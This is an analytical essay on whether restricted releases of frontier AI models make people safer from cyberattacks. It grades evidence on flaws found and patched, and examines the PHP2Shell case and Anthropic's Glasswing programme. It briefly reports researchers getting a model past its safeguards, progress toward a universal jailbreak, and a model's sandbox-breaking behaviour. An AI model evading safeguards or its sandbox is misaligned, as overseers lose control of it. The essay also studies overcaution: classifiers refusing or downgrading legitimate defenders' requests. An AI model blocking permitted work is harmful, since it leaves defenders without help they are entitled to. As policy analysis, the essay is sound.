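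How soon those tools arrive affects which kind of access is best. Suppose attackers would get the capability from elsewhere in six months, and that defenders with early access have their 60 patches in place from the start. Over the first year, the expected number of exploitations is:

- 22.5 if the developer gives the model to nobody
- 21.15 if it gives the model only to defenders
- 23.5 if it gives the model to everyone

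Broad release is the worst choice here, even though attackers would have had the capability by about the middle of the year anyway. It is better than withholding only if attackers would otherwise have had the capability in less than about three and a half months. To match the restricted release, broad release would have to produce 154 patches instead of 60.

A longer lead is useful only if defenders keep fixing flaws. The table shows how many exploitations there are per year after attackers catch up, if defenders can patch at most the 400 flaws they found. Without any patches, there would be 25 per year.

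| Length of lead | 10 patches a month | 20 patches a month | 40 patches a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 24.25 | 23.5 | 22 |
| 6 months | 23.5 | 22 | 19 |
| 12 months | 22 | 19 | 15 |

Every entry is below 25, but only three are below the original 20. People end up safer than they were before either side had the model only if the lead is long or patching is fast.

The UK AI Security Institute has estimated that frontier models lead open-weight models in cyber capability by four to seven months. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) summarizes a report by the ratings company Moody's that cited this estimate and examined how slowly organizations install patches. The median time to patch was 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting and 107 days for other flaws. The data dates from February 2026, and organizations may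 have become faster since.

Other figures are consistent with slow patching. *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Detectify, which scans companies' systems for weaknesses, found that 86% to 97% of open critical and high-severity flaws at 1,293 firms were at least 90 days old. A count of open flaws leaves out flaws that firms fixed quickly, so it makes patching look slower than it is. Even so, attackers are much faster. They exploit high-severity flaws in three days on average, according to Rapid7 figures reported by Townsend.

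It also matters who gets the head start. If a bank uses a model to repair its own private software, only the bank and its customers are safer. But a fix to widely used open-source code can protect millions of people who never had access to the model, if they install it. A developer that gives access to only a few partners can therefore make a decent head-start argument, but only if the partners' work also reaches people outside that group.

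Each company says that its competitors are close behind. Critics can reply that this forecast is partly self-fulfilling, because each release gives competitors another reason to hurry. The developer's best response is that the model already exists when the developer decides on access, and withholding it from defenders would not slow competitors down. That is a fair defense of an access decision. It doesn't justify training the model, though launch posts sometimes use it that way.

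### The PHP patches of October 2026

PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of the websites whose server language is known. In October 2026 its maintainers issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run code on a server. AI-assisted audits had revealed the danger, so the case is a useful test of both the hardening and head-start arguments.

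In 2024 a PHP developer, working without AI, noticed the first signs of one of the flaws while fixing a problem found in an outside audit. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), every proposed fix had serious drawbacks, such as breaking existing software, and nobody had found a way for an attacker to run code through the flaw. The security team couldn't agree, and work stalled repeatedly over months. The Foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of PHP's developers, called the delay "a structural failure".

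On August 11, 2026, a researcher at Calif, a security firm auditing PHP as part of an OpenAI program, reported that an attacker could in fact run code this way. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. This is some evidence against Rescorla's worry that different people rarely find the same flaw, though two teams auditing the same software at the same time are more likely than most to overlap. The fix became the Foundation's top security priority, and PHP released it on October 21, 71 days after the reports.

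*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) explained that the maintainers had meant to get the fix to the biggest web hosts before the public release. Shortly before that release, on October 20, a forum user posted the flaws' identifying numbers, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reported. Calif had also mistakenly published a video of its attack working. The Foundation then accused the security company Chainguard of publishing software containing the fix before the agreed time, which let attackers study the fix while most users were still waiting for it. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's requests for comment for *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026). The Foundation brought its disclosure forward by a day, and companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.

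Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reported OpenAI's claim that frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did. The known dates fit that claim. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dated the first recorded exploitation attempts to October 17, more than two months after the August reports but four days before the patch. Whittaker suggested that the attackers had either stolen details of the flaws or found them independently, and the value of the audits depends partly on which it was. If they found the flaws independently, the audits meant that a fix was almost ready when the attacks began, but if they stole the details, the attacks relied on the defenders' discovery.

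The lead also varied widely. Maintainers had 71 days, and some distributors and large hosts got the patch early. Owners of ordinary websites had almost no time, because attackers began mass activity shortly after the release. Many systems could not use the fix at all. Greig cited a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000 had versions too old to receive updates. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of all vulnerable systems might never get a patch.

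By October 25, a suspected China-linked attacker had combined the PHP flaws with another flaw to take over 25 servers, three of them in an environment affiliated with the US government. The targets were firewalls with an outdated version of PHP built in (The Hacker News, *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network*, 2026). Even the new versions of PHP still had flaws. On November 19, PHP patched seven more critical ones, including one left by an incomplete October fix (Arghire, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

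In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued that publishing software flaws tends to favor defenders because a patch is often quick to make and easy to spread. They warned against assuming the same of other AI-related dangers, where a fix may be slow or impossible. The assumption can also fail for software, as with old firewalls running PHP.

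Still, the feared wave of mass website hacks did not come in the first days. Whittaker gave coordinated disclosure much of the credit, since the secrecy had largely held, but also thought defenders had been lucky because the flaws were hard to exploit. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* described a similar situation in late October. I think the case is fairly good evidence for hardening when vetted people find the flaws and coordinate the repair. It is much weaker evidence for a broad release, because PHP's own security workers used Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Daybreak Red, both limited to approved users.

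More access might even have slowed the repair. Between July 1 and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 confirmed flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. According to *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), someone on the team has to read each report and try to reproduce it before reaching a verdict. If a release doubles the number of reports but adds no maintainers, the patch rate in the break-even example may well fall.

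### The cost of refusing defenders

A developer can also argue that its own safeguards leave people exposed, because the model refuses legitimate defenders' requests, those defenders have no good substitute, and some flaws stay unfixed as a result. This argument most naturally supports building more accurate filters or letting verified users do more. It does not justify giving everyone an unrestricted model, because the same refusals also stop some attackers.

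The PHP case supports the premises unusually well. The 2024 problem went unfixed partly because nobody could demonstrate a serious attack, and a demonstrated attack in August 2026 made the fix urgent. A model that refuses to write exploits will sometimes refuse to produce the evidence that would persuade a maintainer to act. The Foundation used Daybreak Red to validate exploits as well as reports.

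Strict checks may exclude many of the people with the fewest other protections. Defenders can apply for verification, as the Foundation's partners did, but volunteers who maintain a small project may have no employer to vouch for them, and an approval that takes two weeks is little help when attackers need three days.

The break-even example gives a rough estimate of this loss. With competitors six months behind, restricted access with 60 patches did as well as broad access with 154. If the checks kept out defenders who would have fixed more than 94 additional flaws, the restriction did more harm than good over that year. If those defenders used another model and fixed the same flaws anyway, the refusals delayed them somewhat, and the argument for loosening the restrictions fails. Counting mistaken refusals is useful, but developers would also have to find out what the refused users did next.

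## Grading the evidence for a defensive benefit

Whichever argument a developer makes, the developer has to show that defenders did something useful with the model. The evidence ranges from a hope stated in a launch post to a measured drop in intrusions. The table ranks the evidence by how close it comes to showing that people are safer, with grade 1 the weakest.

Three kinds of public record help outsiders check a claimed defensive benefit. A CVE entry is a numbered listing in an international catalog of known software flaws. A code commit is a dated change to a program, which anyone can read if the program is open source. A vendor advisory is a notice in which a software maker describes a flaw and lists the affected versions.

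| Grade | Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves out | Where an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Statement of intent | What the developer hopes for | Anything that happened afterwards | Later reports, if the developer named a sum or date |
| 2 | Partner testimonial | One organization liked the model | Organizations that did not | The partner's own advisories and commits |
| 3 | Usage count | People have access and use it | What they did with it | Usually nowhere |
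| 4 | Benchmark run by the developer | The model can do a defined task | Whether anyone is safer as a result | The test itself, if others can run it |
| 5 | Flaws found | How much the model reported | Which flaws are real, new or serious | Published hashes, then CVE entries |
| 6 | Flaws confirmed by an outside firm | A person checked that the flaws are real | Whether anyone will fix them | CVE entries and the firm's reports |
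| 7 | Fixes accepted by maintainers | The maintainers thought a repair worthwhile | Whether users have it | Code commits, vendor advisories |
| 8 | Fixes installed by users | Fewer machines have the flaw | Whether attackers would have used it | Internet scans, update statistics |
| 9 | Measured fall in successful attacks | Fewer people came to harm | The cause, unless there is a comparison group | Incident reports, insurance claims, lists of exploited flaws |

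The grade describes the kind of evidence offered for a claim, and a claim can still be false at any grade. A single public commit is stronger evidence than an unsupported assertion that attacks have fallen.

The grade of evidence a developer needs depends on its argument. A hardening claim needs grade 9 evidence, or grade 8 with a good reason to think attackers would have used the flaws. A head-start claim needs grade 8 evidence with dates. An offset claim can rest on other gains, but then the developer has to measure them.

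### Intentions, testimonials and usage

Most of the grade 1 evidence comes from launch posts. Anthropic wrote of the potential to do profound good for the world when it announced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. No later event could prove this claim wrong, because a model can have potential that nobody uses.

A testimonial is better evidence if the developer did not choose it. In May 2026, a Microsoft engineer asked at an internal meeting whether Mythos Preview had lived up to Anthropic's hype, and a manager said it had. ProPublica's reporters viewed a recording of the meeting. Their story, republished on Techdirt's *bug hunting* page, also described a slide crediting the model with finding 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in Microsoft's SharePoint software in April. The manager was speaking to colleagues, not customers, and also described engineers in "a mad dash" to keep up with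 the repairs, the sort of detail that quotations in launch posts rarely include.

Usage counts are hard to check because the developer holds the logs. They also rise whenever the developer admits more people, whatever those people do. If OpenAI gives thousands of security workers a less restricted model, that number shows demand for the model. To show a benefit, OpenAI would have to report how many sessions ended in a fix.

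### Benchmarks

A benchmark shows what a model can do under set conditions, and many cyber benchmarks measure how well it finds or exploits flaws. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 lists four cyber tests: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, a test on Firefox 147, and one based on OSS-Fuzz, Google's program for testing open-source code. All four measure capabilities that would also be useful to an attacker.

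Models can look less capable in tests of repair. In *Claude Fable 5*, Compagna (2026) tested the model of that name on 200 real vulnerability-fixing tasks. It scored 59.8% for code that worked but only 19.0% for code that was secure. Compagna also pointed out that Anthropic's headline cyber tests mostly measure offense. Compagna's employer, Endor Labs, is a security vendor with an interest in showing that AI-written code needs checking.

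Fable 5's safeguards against attackers also make it harder for outsiders to check the developer's figures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate the model because the safeguards blocked some prompts or rerouted them to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. A low score for Fable 5 may therefore partly reflect Opus 4.8's performance.

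### From flaws found to fixes accepted

A program's headline figure can vary widely depending on the grade of evidence it counts. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidate flaws from its scans of open-source software and 629 that maintainers had patched, a sixtyfold difference. No person had yet reviewed most of the candidates, so the gap reflects a shortage of reviewers at least as much as model errors.

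Flaws described as "found" may also be unconfirmed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or "vulnerability hypothesis" that Claude produced, before any review. The hashes Anthropic publishes also cover the severity ratings as they stood at the time, so outsiders can eventually check whether Anthropic revised them. Until Anthropic releases the text, though, outsiders can't tell whether a flaw is real.

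Anthropic hired six outside firms to reproduce its findings. Their confirmation shows that a flaw is real, but Anthropic counts a flaw as confirmed even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. It also sends some findings straight to maintainers with no outside check, so its count of reported flaws includes some that no outside firm has confirmed. In November it published a correction lowering three of its totals, mainly because many reported flaws had turned out to be duplicates of its other findings. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact than the number of confirmed flaws.

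CVE entries are useful evidence, but they take time to appear. *Behind the Mythos hype, Glasswing has just one confirmed CVE* (CSO Online, 2026) reports that on April 16, nine days after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, the security company VulnCheck could publicly attribute just one confirmed entry to the project. By November, Anthropic counted 230 from its own scans. Coordinated disclosure keeps many flaws private until there is a fix, so a low count in the first weeks is weak evidence against a developer.

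In *Disclosed CVEs*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Emberson (2026) counted about 1,300 high- and critical-severity entries from notable organizations in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. This is good outside evidence that defenders were disclosing far more flaws. But several companies' models were in use by then, so the count doesn't show how much of the increase was due to Mythos. It also doesn't show whether attacks rose or fell.

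For most outsiders, a commit is the best evidence they can check themselves. It shows that the maintainers thought the flaw was worth fixing, but not that the fix worked. PHP's maintainers, for example, had to revisit an incomplete October fix in November. Outsiders cannot read the code of closed software such as SharePoint, so they have to rely on a vendor advisory instead.

### Installed fixes and fewer attacks

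Software makers can often see which versions their customers run, and researchers can estimate this by scanning the internet, as they did for outdated versions of PHP. AI developers could commission such scans for the most serious flaws their models find. Scans work poorly for software that can't be reached from the internet, including the software in much hospital and factory equipment.

A model's effect on the number of attacks is harder to measure because other things change at the same time. Suppose attackers exploited 50 flaws last year in projects that a model had scanned, and 40 this year. If the number in similar projects without scans fell from 50 to 42, about 2 of the 10 fewer exploited flaws can be attributed to the scans. The US cybersecurity agency CISA's public list of flaws known to have been exploited would be a reasonable place to start, although it omits attacks that nobody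 noticed.

### Recurring faults

The most common fault is that developers count software flaws without asking what existing tools would have found. Outsiders can sometimes supply the comparison. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), a programmer's post on the blog *I've done some things*, tests whether models can find flaws from Anthropic's public dashboard without hints, using each program's code from just before the fix. The programmer first checked that Claude Opus 4.7 could recognize each flaw when pointed to it. The test set has nine flaws, all believed to be too recent for the models to have read about in training.

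The test makes clever use of public records, but it has two opposing biases. It leaves out flaws that Opus could not recognize, which makes it easier for other models. It also includes only flaws that Mythos found, so it cannot reveal any that Mythos missed and another model would have caught.

Maintainers can make a rougher comparison. The developer known as pancake, who maintains the code-analysis tool radare2 as a hobby, received 372 reports from Anthropic's scanner for open-source projects and spotted no false positives. In *Myths in R2Land* (2026), pancake wrote that OpenAI's Daybreak had already scanned the project and that its bugs were fixed early in the year, so Mythos "really did find way more". This comparison is more informative than the number of reports alone, but the OpenAI scan was months older, and pancake gave much of the credit to Anthropic's private harness, the software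 that builds the program, runs it and verifies each finding. A buyer choosing between the models would want to see both run in the same harness.

Counting flaws by a model's own severity ratings can overstate how many are serious, even when most of the flaws are real. In an early update on Glasswing, Anthropic reported that people, mostly at outside firms, had assessed 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They found that 1,587 were valid but confirmed only 1,094, or 62.4% of those assessed, as high or critical. Almost 500 were real but less severe than the model had rated them. If the 62.4% rate held across all 6,202 flaws the model had rated that highly, about 3,900 would be high or critical.

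A maintainer's rating is usually the best, because the maintainer knows how people run the software. Some maintainers may play down flaws in their own work, so a large disagreement with an outside firm is worth investigating.

AI developers also choose their partners, and those partners tend to have staff. According to pancake, more than 100 developers worked on Mozilla's hardening of Firefox over roughly two months. At radare2, one person had to handle 372 reports under a published policy of fixing known vulnerabilities within 24 hours. A high patch rate at Mozilla is therefore weak evidence of what the same model would achieve across open-source software.

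Finally, developers present capability as if it were benefit. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five attack chains that an unreleased model had produced. One took over Chrome after a single click, and another ran code on Linux machines with no action by the user. The others affected Safari, Windows and the Android lock screen. The post ends with a section on what this means for defenders. The attack chains are evidence of capability, which could equally be used to argue against release. Any patches that came out of the work are a real benefit, and commits or advisories can prove them.

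### The launch of Claude Mythos 5.2

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explained that Fable 5.2 is the public version and that organizations must apply for Mythos 5.2. Most of the defensive evidence concerned Mythos, so it is relevant to whether vetted organizations should get a less restricted model but has little bearing on the public release of Fable.

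The main result deserves grade 4. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 previously published flaws (about 1,639) on a test called CVE Rediscovery, while Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off found 81.3% (about 1,487). The gap is around seven times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. A developer can describe the gap as Mythos finding 10% more flaws than Opus or missing 44% fewer, and can choose the more favorable figure.

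Turning off Opus's safeguards was fair, because vetted security teams can apply for advanced cyber access to both models. But the comparison covers only Anthropic's models. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* adds a score of 78.3% for Mythos 5.1 but none for any competitor. For a different cyber test, the table includes OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but according to a footnote, the labs' scores come from different tasks, so the two numbers can't be compared.

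Published flaws are imperfect test material because a model may have read about them in training. Anthropic describes its methods in the system card, where readers can check whether it gives the flaws' publication dates and the number of false alarms. Scores for competitors' models and ordinary code scanners on the same flaws would make this evidence a strong grade 4. It can't go higher because finding an already published flaw doesn't protect anyone new.

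Anthropic also cited a security firm's finding that every other frontier model the firm tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. This type of evidence is grade 6, but it deserves about grade 2 as long as the firm is unnamed, because readers have only Anthropic's word for it and cannot ask who confirmed the bugs or which other models were tested. The precision of the finding also depends on the number of bugs, since the 95% confidence interval for the true share would be about 5% to 45% with 12 bugs and 14% to 20% with 600.

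However, the other models together found five in six of the bugs, so a team with access to all of those models would have found most of the bugs without Mythos. The figure also omits any bugs that the other models found and Mythos missed.

This evidence is in some tension with the hardening argument. Attackers are most likely to find the bugs that several models can find, so fixing those prevents the most attacks, but defenders didn't need Mythos to find them. Mythos's distinctive contribution is the bugs that only it found, which attackers without it are less likely to discover. The best case for Mythos is a head-start argument, that attackers will eventually have an equally good model and defenders can fix these bugs before then. The firm could raise the grade by publishing its name, the models and settings it used, the full overlap in the bugs they found, and CVE entries as fixes come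 out.

The third item was a quotation from Brian Grinstead, a distinguished engineer at Mozilla, who said that each round of work with Claude models had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find", and that Mythos 5.2 had still roughly doubled the "vulnerability discovery metrics" of Mythos 5.1. The quotation is grade 2 evidence, but a good example of it, because Grinstead is named, knows the code, and made a claim that Mozilla's records could confirm or refute. But Grinstead works for a partner that collaborated closely with Anthropic all year, and Anthropic chose the quotation.

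The doubling is hard to interpret without knowing which metrics Grinstead meant and whether the two scanning campaigns covered the same code at the same cost. If they did, the result is impressive, but it also means that the earlier campaign missed many bugs. An attacker with a later model might likewise find bugs that this one missed. Mozilla could raise the claim to grade 7 by listing the bugs and linking each to its fix. Firefox updates itself on most machines, so the claim would then be close to grade 8.

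One smaller piece of evidence did concern Fable. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than with Fable 5.1 and said the safeguards were just as robust. This is grade 3 evidence that refusals now hinder defenders less often. It would be much stronger if an outsider had sorted a sample of the newly allowed requests into harmless and harmful.

### Controlled comparisons of defenders

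A controlled comparison gives the model to some defenders and not to others, preferably at random, and compares how the two groups perform. Microsoft published one in January 2024 for Copilot for Security, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Experienced security analysts with the assistant were 22% faster and 7% more accurate than those without it. Microsoft ran the trial on its own product. The tasks were analysts' work such as summarizing incidents, so the result isn't evidence of a benefit in finding or fixing software flaws. The model is also very old now.

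Microsoft also has evidence from real security teams. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (James Bono and colleagues, 2024) found that adopting the assistant was associated with a 30% shorter average time to resolve an incident. The organizations chose whether to adopt it, so better-run ones may have been more likely to do so, and Bono and colleagues acknowledged that they could not establish the cause.

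Some of Anthropic's published comparisons measure something other than what defenders gain by having a model. *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), for example, tested four ways of using models to find logic bugs, in which a program breaks its own implicit rules without crashing. The simplest methods worked best, which is useful to a defender who already has a model.

For biology, the Mythos 5.2 system card gives estimates of what people could have done without the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages about an exercise in which 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work unaided would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. People often misjudge how long a task they didn't do would have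 taken. In addition, none of the reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so some of the time saved was on plans that would probably fail.

A randomized trial of scans for software flaws would be fairly easy to run, because developers already ration access. Suppose 200 open-source projects apply for a scan and the developer can scan only 100 this quarter. It could choose those 100 by lot and scan the rest six months later. In the meantime, an outside group would count the fixes installed in each half and the serious flaws reported by other people. Successful attacks on any one project are rare, so 200 projects might be too few to detect a change in the number of attacks. But the trial could show whether the scans led to repairs that would not otherwise have happened, and whether they left fewer serious flaws for others to find.

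## Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on February 24, 2026. In tests, the model found and exploited zero-day flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance. Anthropic attributes this hacking skill to the model's strength in coding and reasoning. On April 7, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to the model through Project Glasswing and withheld it from the public.

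Anthropic explained the decision in the model's system card, the first it had published for a model that it was not making generally available. Anthropic reasoned that the skills that made the model useful for defense could also speed up attacks if everyone had it, so it gave access to a small number of partners "to prioritize its use for cyber defense". According to a footnote, the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk remained low for the dangers that the policy does cover, such as biological weapons. The section on the release decision does not estimate how much harm a general release would have done or how much good the partners would do.

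### The arguments for restricting access

Anthropic relied mainly on the head-start argument. In the launch post, it warned that capabilities like those of Mythos would soon spread, possibly to developers less committed to safety, and that defenders needed to act first. *Claude Project Glasswing*, an Anthropic product page, uses the words "head start". On June 2, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards. On that timeline, the defenders' lead would end between December 2026 and June 2027.

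Anthropic also made the hardening argument. It expected partners to repair software that makes up much of the world's shared attack surface, and in May it described a future in which hacking is "far less prevalent". It gave no date, so the prediction is hard to test.

The argument about refusals appeared only in a footnote to the launch post. Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on an Opus model, and security professionals could apply for an exemption if the safeguards blocked their work. Anthropic did not argue that the benefits of the restricted release would offset extra attacks, and it had little need to while it was keeping the model away from attackers.

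### The open-source figures of May 22

Anthropic's first detailed figures came from its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, which it ran separately from its partners' work.

| Step | Flaws | How Anthropic got the number |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | Mythos Preview reported them, at every level of severity |
| Rated high or critical | 6,202 | The model's own rating, covering 27% of candidates |
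| Assessed | 1,752 | Six outside firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 28% of the highly rated flaws |
| Valid | 1,587 | 90.6% of the assessed flaws were real |
| Confirmed high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% of the assessed flaws were real and that serious |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | High or critical flaws only, including some that no firm had checked |
| Patched | 75 | 14% of the reported flaws |

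Anthropic projected nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws by applying the confirmed share of assessed flaws (1,094 of 1,752) to all 6,202 highly rated flaws, which gives 3,873. This assumes that the 4,450 unassessed flaws would be confirmed at the same rate.

That assumption would be safe if the sample were random, with a margin of error of only about 120 flaws either way. But Anthropic did not describe the sample as random, and people working through a long list often start with the clearest or most alarming items. If only 40% of the unassessed flaws held up, the total would be about 2,900. The projection could also be too low, because it leaves out any serious flaws among the 16,817 that the model rated medium or low.

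Duplicates may have inflated the projection further. Anthropic's public ledger lists a hash for each flaw the company has reported or plans to report. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counted 1,654 duplicates among the ledger's 7,349 entries in November, or 23%. Removing the same share from the projection would leave about 3,000 flaws. This adjustment is rough because many findings on the ledger had never been reviewed by an outside firm.

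The 530 reported flaws are not all among the 1,094 confirmed ones, because some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its findings without waiting for an outside check. By May, Anthropic had sent 1,129 findings this way, 175 of which the model rated high or critical. As many as a third of the 530 may therefore have had their severity assessed only by the model. Anthropic had yet to report a further 827 confirmed flaws.

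### Why there were so few patches

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches:

- Most maintainers were still early in the 90 days that they usually get before a finder publishes the details, so many more patches would arrive soon.
- Some maintainers fix flaws without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic was probably missing some patches.
- Maintainers already had too much to do, and Mythos Preview was adding to it. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

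Anthropic also reported that a high or critical flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average can include only flaws already patched, and 455 of the 530 were still open, so it left out the slow repairs.

The latest figures, which Anthropic published in November, make it possible to test the first reason. They cover all severities and all Claude models, so they are not comparable with 75 patches out of 530. The totals for all severities that Anthropic published in May are a better match.

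| All severities | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |

The patched share doubled, from 6% to 12%, so Anthropic was right that more patches were coming. But it had reported 1,596 flaws by May 22, and the 90 days had run out for all of them by August 20. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those flaws, nearly 1,000 would still have had no known patch in November. Some of them were probably duplicates, and maintainers may have fixed others quietly, but overload is still the most likely explanation for much of the gap.

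Over those five months, maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month, while Anthropic's count of reported flaws grew by more than 600 a month. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the reports open in November. Anthropic had forecast that rival models could arrive as early as December 2026, but in November 88% of the flaws it had reported still had no known patch. These figures only weakly support the head-start argument for open-source software.

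Anthropic responded in October with OSS Scanner, a free tool that lets maintainers request scans and sort through the findings themselves. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities by then but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. The tool removes a bottleneck at Anthropic but gives maintainers more to check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and had analyzed 34 by early November. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low severity, with the rest undecided. The maintainer of radare2 had found no false positives in 372 reports, so results seem to vary widely between projects.

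#### What outsiders can confirm

Outsiders can confirm only some of the 629 patches individually. VulnCheck found 217 flaws marked as fixed on Anthropic's ledger. Much of the difference is probably due to delay, because Anthropic reveals a flaw's details only after the disclosure period ends, usually around 45 days after a patch. There was also a gap in June, when VulnCheck saw 27 fixed flaws on the ledger while Anthropic was claiming 88 published advisories.

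Anthropic has added fixes to the ledger slowly, though. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) had counted 202 in early September, so it added only 15 in about two months.

Garrity also searched more widely, through CVE entries, advisories and changes to Linux, and found 442 CVE entries that he could attribute to Anthropic. Attackers had exploited two of these flaws, one in the publishing system Ghost and one in a file server made by Rejetto. Hardening could explain the low number, since maintainers may have fixed the other flaws before attackers could use them. Attackers' lack of interest in most of those flaws would explain it equally well, in which case fixing them prevented few attacks.

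### Partners' own results

According to Anthropic, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software by May 22, far more than the open-source scan found. Two of Anthropic's examples show how much the quality of the evidence can vary.

Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Outsiders can look for these fixes in Firefox's open-source code and Mozilla's published security advisories. The advisories will probably list fewer than 271 CVE entries, because Mozilla sometimes groups many memory errors under one entry. The comparison with Opus is less reliable, since Mozilla may have put far more work into the later search.

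Cloudflare, which delivers and protects much of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs with the model, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Its team considered the model's false positive rate better than that of human testers. But the bugs were in Cloudflare's own critical systems, most of which outsiders cannot inspect, and Anthropic did not say how many Cloudflare had fixed. The Firefox figure is therefore better evidence, though it is much smaller.

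In October, Anthropic raised the partners' total for April to July to at least 129,000 verified flaws, and reported another 5,500 from open-source scanning through October. More than 33,000 of all these flaws were high or critical in severity, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic based the figures on a survey that only some partners had answered, and expected the true impact to be at least five times higher.

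For the total to be five times higher, partners that did not answer the survey would need to have found four times as many flaws as those that did. That is possible if only about a fifth of partners answered. But partners with impressive results are more likely to respond, and the projection of 3,900 has the same problem. Verified flaws have not necessarily been fixed, and public records can confirm few of them because most are in private code.

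### One model, two releases

On June 9, Anthropic released one model under two names. It offered Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic could now vary what each group was able to do without training separate models.

Fable switches to Claude Opus 4.8 for risky requests based on classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and answers. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described Opus as lacking the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. A security worker whose request triggers the cyber classifier therefore gets a weaker model's answer, not necessarily a refusal.

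The classifiers also block ambiguous requests, such as a request to find security flaws, and Anthropic deliberately extended them to some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this extra coverage a "safety margin". Someone who finds a small gap in the safeguards will probably get something in the margin and not something dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

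A week before the launch, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release. On June 9, it called its safeguards "robust enough". The work may have been nearly finished, since the company had doubled the staff working on it during the previous month. As evidence, Anthropic said that outsiders in a bug bounty had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that would unlock a whole class of harmful behavior. However, the UK AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a brief initial test.

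The head-start argument supports giving Mythos 5 to vetted defenders, but not releasing Fable 5 to everyone, because Fable blocks most of the work that made Mythos valuable to defenders. Anthropic justified Fable's release mainly by its safeguards and its usefulness for other work, such as software engineering and research.

### The cost to legitimate users

Anthropic reported at launch that Fable's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Most sessions had nothing to do with security, so security workers must have encountered blocks far more often than average.

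Anthropic tightened Fable's safeguards within weeks. Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls, which led Anthropic to suspend the model. Before restoring it on July 1, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. The company acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but gave no figure for the increase. It also said that several weaker models could find the same flaws, so the classifier inconvenienced legitimate users to withhold help that attackers could get elsewhere.

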